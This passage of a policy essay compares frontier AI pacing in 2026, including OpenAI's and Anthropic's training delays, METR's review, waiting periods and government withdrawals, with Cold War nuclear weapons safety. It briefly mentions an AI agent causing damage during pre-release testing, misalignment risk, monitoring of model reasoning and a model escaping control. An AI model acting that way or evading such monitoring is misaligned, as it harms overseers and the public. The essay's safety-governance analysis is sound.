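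Amodei had a commercial interest in how people saw a competitor's accident, but he argued against treating it as one company's failure. The accident also exposed a weakness in pre-release testing, which usually assumes that a model can do little harm until customers have it. An agent that can use a computer network may cause damage during the test.

OpenAI then changed its plans. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The company set out to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work.

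Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which called for stronger safeguards, so the framework affected a product the company wanted to sell.

OpenAI was also rewriting that framework at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring takes about 20 percent extra computing. If that is added to what a job already needs, the same machines can do about a sixth less work. Few companies would accept such a reduction for show. Even so, a company that revises its rules when an important product is about to be judged by them should expect suspicion, even if the new rules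 are stricter.

By late September, OpenAI wanted the checks to begin earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) may continue. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case (an organized argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable). Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that matching those industries' rigor will be hard because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody designed.

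### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. It had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

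In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that a careful company at the front of the field can raise standards at the others. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works partly through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that although a leading company has more influence, it also speeds up the whole field.

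Critics think that drawback is too great. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that the standard at Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

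Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

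The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research and development would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect.

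Amodei was describing how far a product might slip behind its competitors, while Lifland was estimating when AI in general would become dangerous. Neither number directly measures safety. If engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic also sacrificed less than a six-week delay would suggest, because it kept most of its technical progress.

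Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. We can infer little about the reason from one morning's trading in a newly listed company, and investors may simply have judged that Anthropic could withstand the delay. Still, the rise suggests that a company can announce a delay for safety without an immediate fall in its share price.

Other measures may matter more. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then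 help build even better ones.

According to Lifland, a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, instead calculate the delay to superintelligence, as 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. They say the delays would be this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because they calculated them with the AI Futures Project's own model.

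Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day rule would provide about a third of one year. Lifland thinks even two years is too little, because learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years. He wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the technology first. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take and whether a deal with China is possible.

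OpenAI has also held back. According to an AI-assisted summary of a post by its leaders, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company paused work on its strongest models, including testing, while it improved its safeguards, and expected to lose some ground to competitors as a result. OpenAI argued that a company can fall behind if it alone shows restraint, and proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards. It left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass the check.

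### Outside reviewers and the government

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, partly checked it in October 2026 by reviewing Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

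A clean safety record is as ambiguous for AI models as it was for the bombs that did not explode. If a model has done no harm, nobody can tell from that alone whether its training worked or it lacked the ability to do serious damage. The second possibility is worse for AI because the companies are trying to make their models more capable. Anthropic withheld some examples from the published report, and seeing them led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

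In his September essay, Amodei promised to go further by giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they could examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished product. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, but it does so voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Amodei wants the law to require such access at every frontier company, along with testing by government agencies or government-licensed organizations.

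*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the companies police themselves at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one. A rule that froze the current ranking would benefit the leader. This is a good reason to distrust the details of a company's proposal, but it does not make mandatory testing a bad idea. Amodei also wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable for harm, even if they comply with AI legislation.

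The American government has already intervened, though irregularly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

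Officials therefore took two commercial products out of use within days and kept them out for less than three weeks. The SRAM-A missile stayed on alert for about sixteen years after experts first raised safety concerns. Governments seem to find it easier to withdraw a company's product than their own weapon, but the faster decisions were not necessarily better. The weapons reviewers had written standards and a recognized, if slow, procedure, while a company with only an official's request to guide it cannot know in advance what will satisfy the official.

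### Is it an arms race?

Many researchers reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, collects their main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Most of the scholars in the review agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could include a race in military applications.

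Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it can supply concepts and warnings even if the two technologies are not closely alike, and that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The 43 works she covers all draw on nuclear history to say something about AI, so they unsurprisingly treat it as useful. But her argument is sound for the narrower subject of safety engineering, because a tight deadline can lead an engineer to leave out a safeguard in either a warhead or a chatbot.

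Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a stronger objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They consider claims of an AI arms race with China largely unfounded, and argue that AI companies use them to justify lower safety standards, especially for military AI. They point out that an AI system is a tool for automating work or supporting decisions, not itself a weapon. They want military users to hold such systems to the standards engineers developed for other critical technology during the Cold War.

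Khlaaf and Myers West can consistently reject one nuclear comparison and rely on another, because they say the Cold War produced strict safety thresholds despite an arms race. Their best example comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb. He proposed that the risk to the public from nuclear power should never exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people, and suggested a design target at least a thousand times lower. He thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide how much is acceptable.

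The weapons record supports only part of this history. The Walske figures came from a Pentagon official writing to the AEC, not from a legislature. They applied to future weapons, so almost half the stockpile still lacked modern protection 22 years later. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that rivalry did not prevent a numerical standard, but the standard did little to make weapons already in service safer until somebody paid to modify or retire them.

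Another worry is that talk of a race could start one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race for superintelligence could end in a rival's victory, a war, or humans losing control of the technology. They doubt that China is committed to racing yet, though President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and a US commission recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead.

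The missile gap is a good precedent for this concern, but satellite photographs helped to correct that mistake, and they cannot show what an AI model can do. Companies can test the models their rivals release, which limits how wrong their estimates can be, but those rivals also have stronger models that they have not released.

Whether frontier AI is in an acute race, as defined for the weapons programs, depends on what the companies believe about their rivals and how they set their schedules. It partly meets the first condition, because many of those involved think automating AI research could soon give somebody a large advantage. The second condition fits 2025 better than late 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic postponed work on their most capable models. Neither stopped, and a six-week delay could be a short break in an acute race, but a company that set its schedule only by its rivals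 would not have delayed.

### What carries over

In the weapons programs, deadlines did the most harm to features that someone could argue were unnecessary. The W49's designers dropped its arming switch because they considered it unnecessary, and the replacement came after Air Force reviewers had examined the design. An AI company under pressure could just as easily drop a slow exploratory test because an automated one seems to cover the same ground. The Air Force reviewers helped because they were already at work before the rush began. A company that appoints evaluators only when a difficult release is approaching will get less from them.

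Once a warhead was in service, the deadline had passed and technicians could correct what had gone wrong, but an AI company usually has another model on the way within months. If safety work can recover only after a rush, it may never recover at a company that rushes one release after another.

**Readiness.** Strategic Air Command put bombs on alert that their designers had not examined for that purpose, and the AEC found out only when parts began to fail. The nearest equivalent in AI is internal use, since a company can use a model for its own research long before customers see it and give it more freedom than any customer would have. Testing only the version for sale will miss this. Amodei's waiting period and embedded evaluators both address the problem, and the Strategic Air Command case supports also telling the people responsible for safety about a new use before it begins.

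Everyday use gives AI companies far more evidence than weapons engineers had. The Air Force could never have had the three million accidents needed to confirm its one-in-a-million standard, but a popular model may handle that many conversations in a day. Companies can therefore measure reliability very well for common faults.

Rare and serious faults are harder to find. Millions of requests for recipes and computer code provide little evidence of how a swarm of agents will behave with new tools and a difficult goal. The dispute over missile tests involved the same problem, because people had to judge whether a single carefully prepared launch resembled a launch in wartime. New models also replace old ones quickly, as the versions of Atlas did, so a good record for one model is only a rough guide to the next.

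AI models are also harder than warheads to make safe by design. An environmental sensing device worked because a warhead had one intended use, with a distinctive flight that an accident was unlikely to imitate. A general-purpose model has many legitimate uses, and no comparable signal separates them from misuse. The same request for help with a security flaw may come from someone repairing a network or someone attacking it, so a filter that stops more attackers will usually block more legitimate users too. Weapons designers faced the same always/never problem, but AI companies also risk losing paying customers when they block legitimate requests.

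Fitting better safety devices to old weapons took decades. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model for every customer at once, so such repairs need not take as long as they did for weapons. The weapons record does apply to models whose weights have been published or stolen, because the developer cannot recall the copies. That is one reason to protect the weights before training a more dangerous model, as Anthropic said it was doing.

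Even if monitoring can be added quickly, it takes computing power for as long as the model runs, whereas a bomb needed its new switch only once. A manager who needs that computing power for another product will have a reason to cut back on monitoring every month, and customers may not notice. Fowler's opponents at Sandia made a similar argument in 1974, when they wanted to spend retrofit money on research.

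Customers can also encourage safety, an influence that had no counterpart in the weapons program. Businesses may pay more for a model that does not leak their secrets or attack their networks, and Amodei says that job candidates and customers reward careful practices. This gives companies a reason to prevent failures that buyers can see, but a much weaker reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought anything. Mowshowitz similarly considers legal liability vital but insufficient because the incentives do not line up.

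AI has no agreed risk limit comparable to the Walske figures. OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do and triggers stronger safeguards, but it sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. A numerical limit would be hard to verify. Drell and his colleagues thought it physically impossible to confirm a probability of one in a million for every kind of weapons accident, and AI developers understand their products less well than weapons engineers understood a switch. The figure was still useful to Sandia because it gave "safe enough" a definite meaning, which let engineers show that older bombs fell short. Without an agreed limit, METR and Anthropic can both call a risk low and mean different things.

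The clearest lesson from the weapons record concerns independent review. Reviewers were useful when they knew the technology well, could see the actual designs and could reach someone with the power to act. The Klee Committee had all three advantages, but for sixteen years Peurifoy could not reach anyone with that power. METR has the knowledge and some of the access, but no power to delay a model. The Commerce Department has shown that it can remove a model from the market, though nobody outside the department knows how well its officials understood the model they removed. Combining METR's knowledge with the department's power would probably improve safety more than adding reviewers to either organization.

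Reviewers also need to be free to report unwelcome findings. The Drell panel criticized safety groups in which most members reported to the service that wanted the weapon. Embedded evaluators could face a similar problem if the company can choose them, edit their findings or end their access. A legal right of access would help, as would a rule letting them publish a disagreement without the company's permission.

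**Sharing safety methods.** Companies gain little by keeping a general safety idea secret, and Amodei wants them to copy one another's published methods. Details are more sensitive, as they were with coded locks, because a precise description of a filter may help somebody evade it. Competing companies also face legal difficulties in making some kinds of agreement, so Amodei thinks those agreements will need government support. Sandia and Los Alamos did not face that obstacle because they had the same owner.

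Leaks also limit secrecy. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that ideas leaked even from Los Alamos, so a leading AI team should expect rivals to stay close behind and should not leave its safety research until the last moment. The argument is stronger for ideas, which a few people can carry out of a building, than for the expensive computers needed to use them.

Rival countries have barely begun to share safety information. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes American steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires little trust, because a government can warn that a model has escaped control without explaining how it built the model. Mutual inspection of training runs would reveal much more. In his 1962 speech about locks, McNaughton similarly described a safeguard to the Soviet Union while keeping its design secret.
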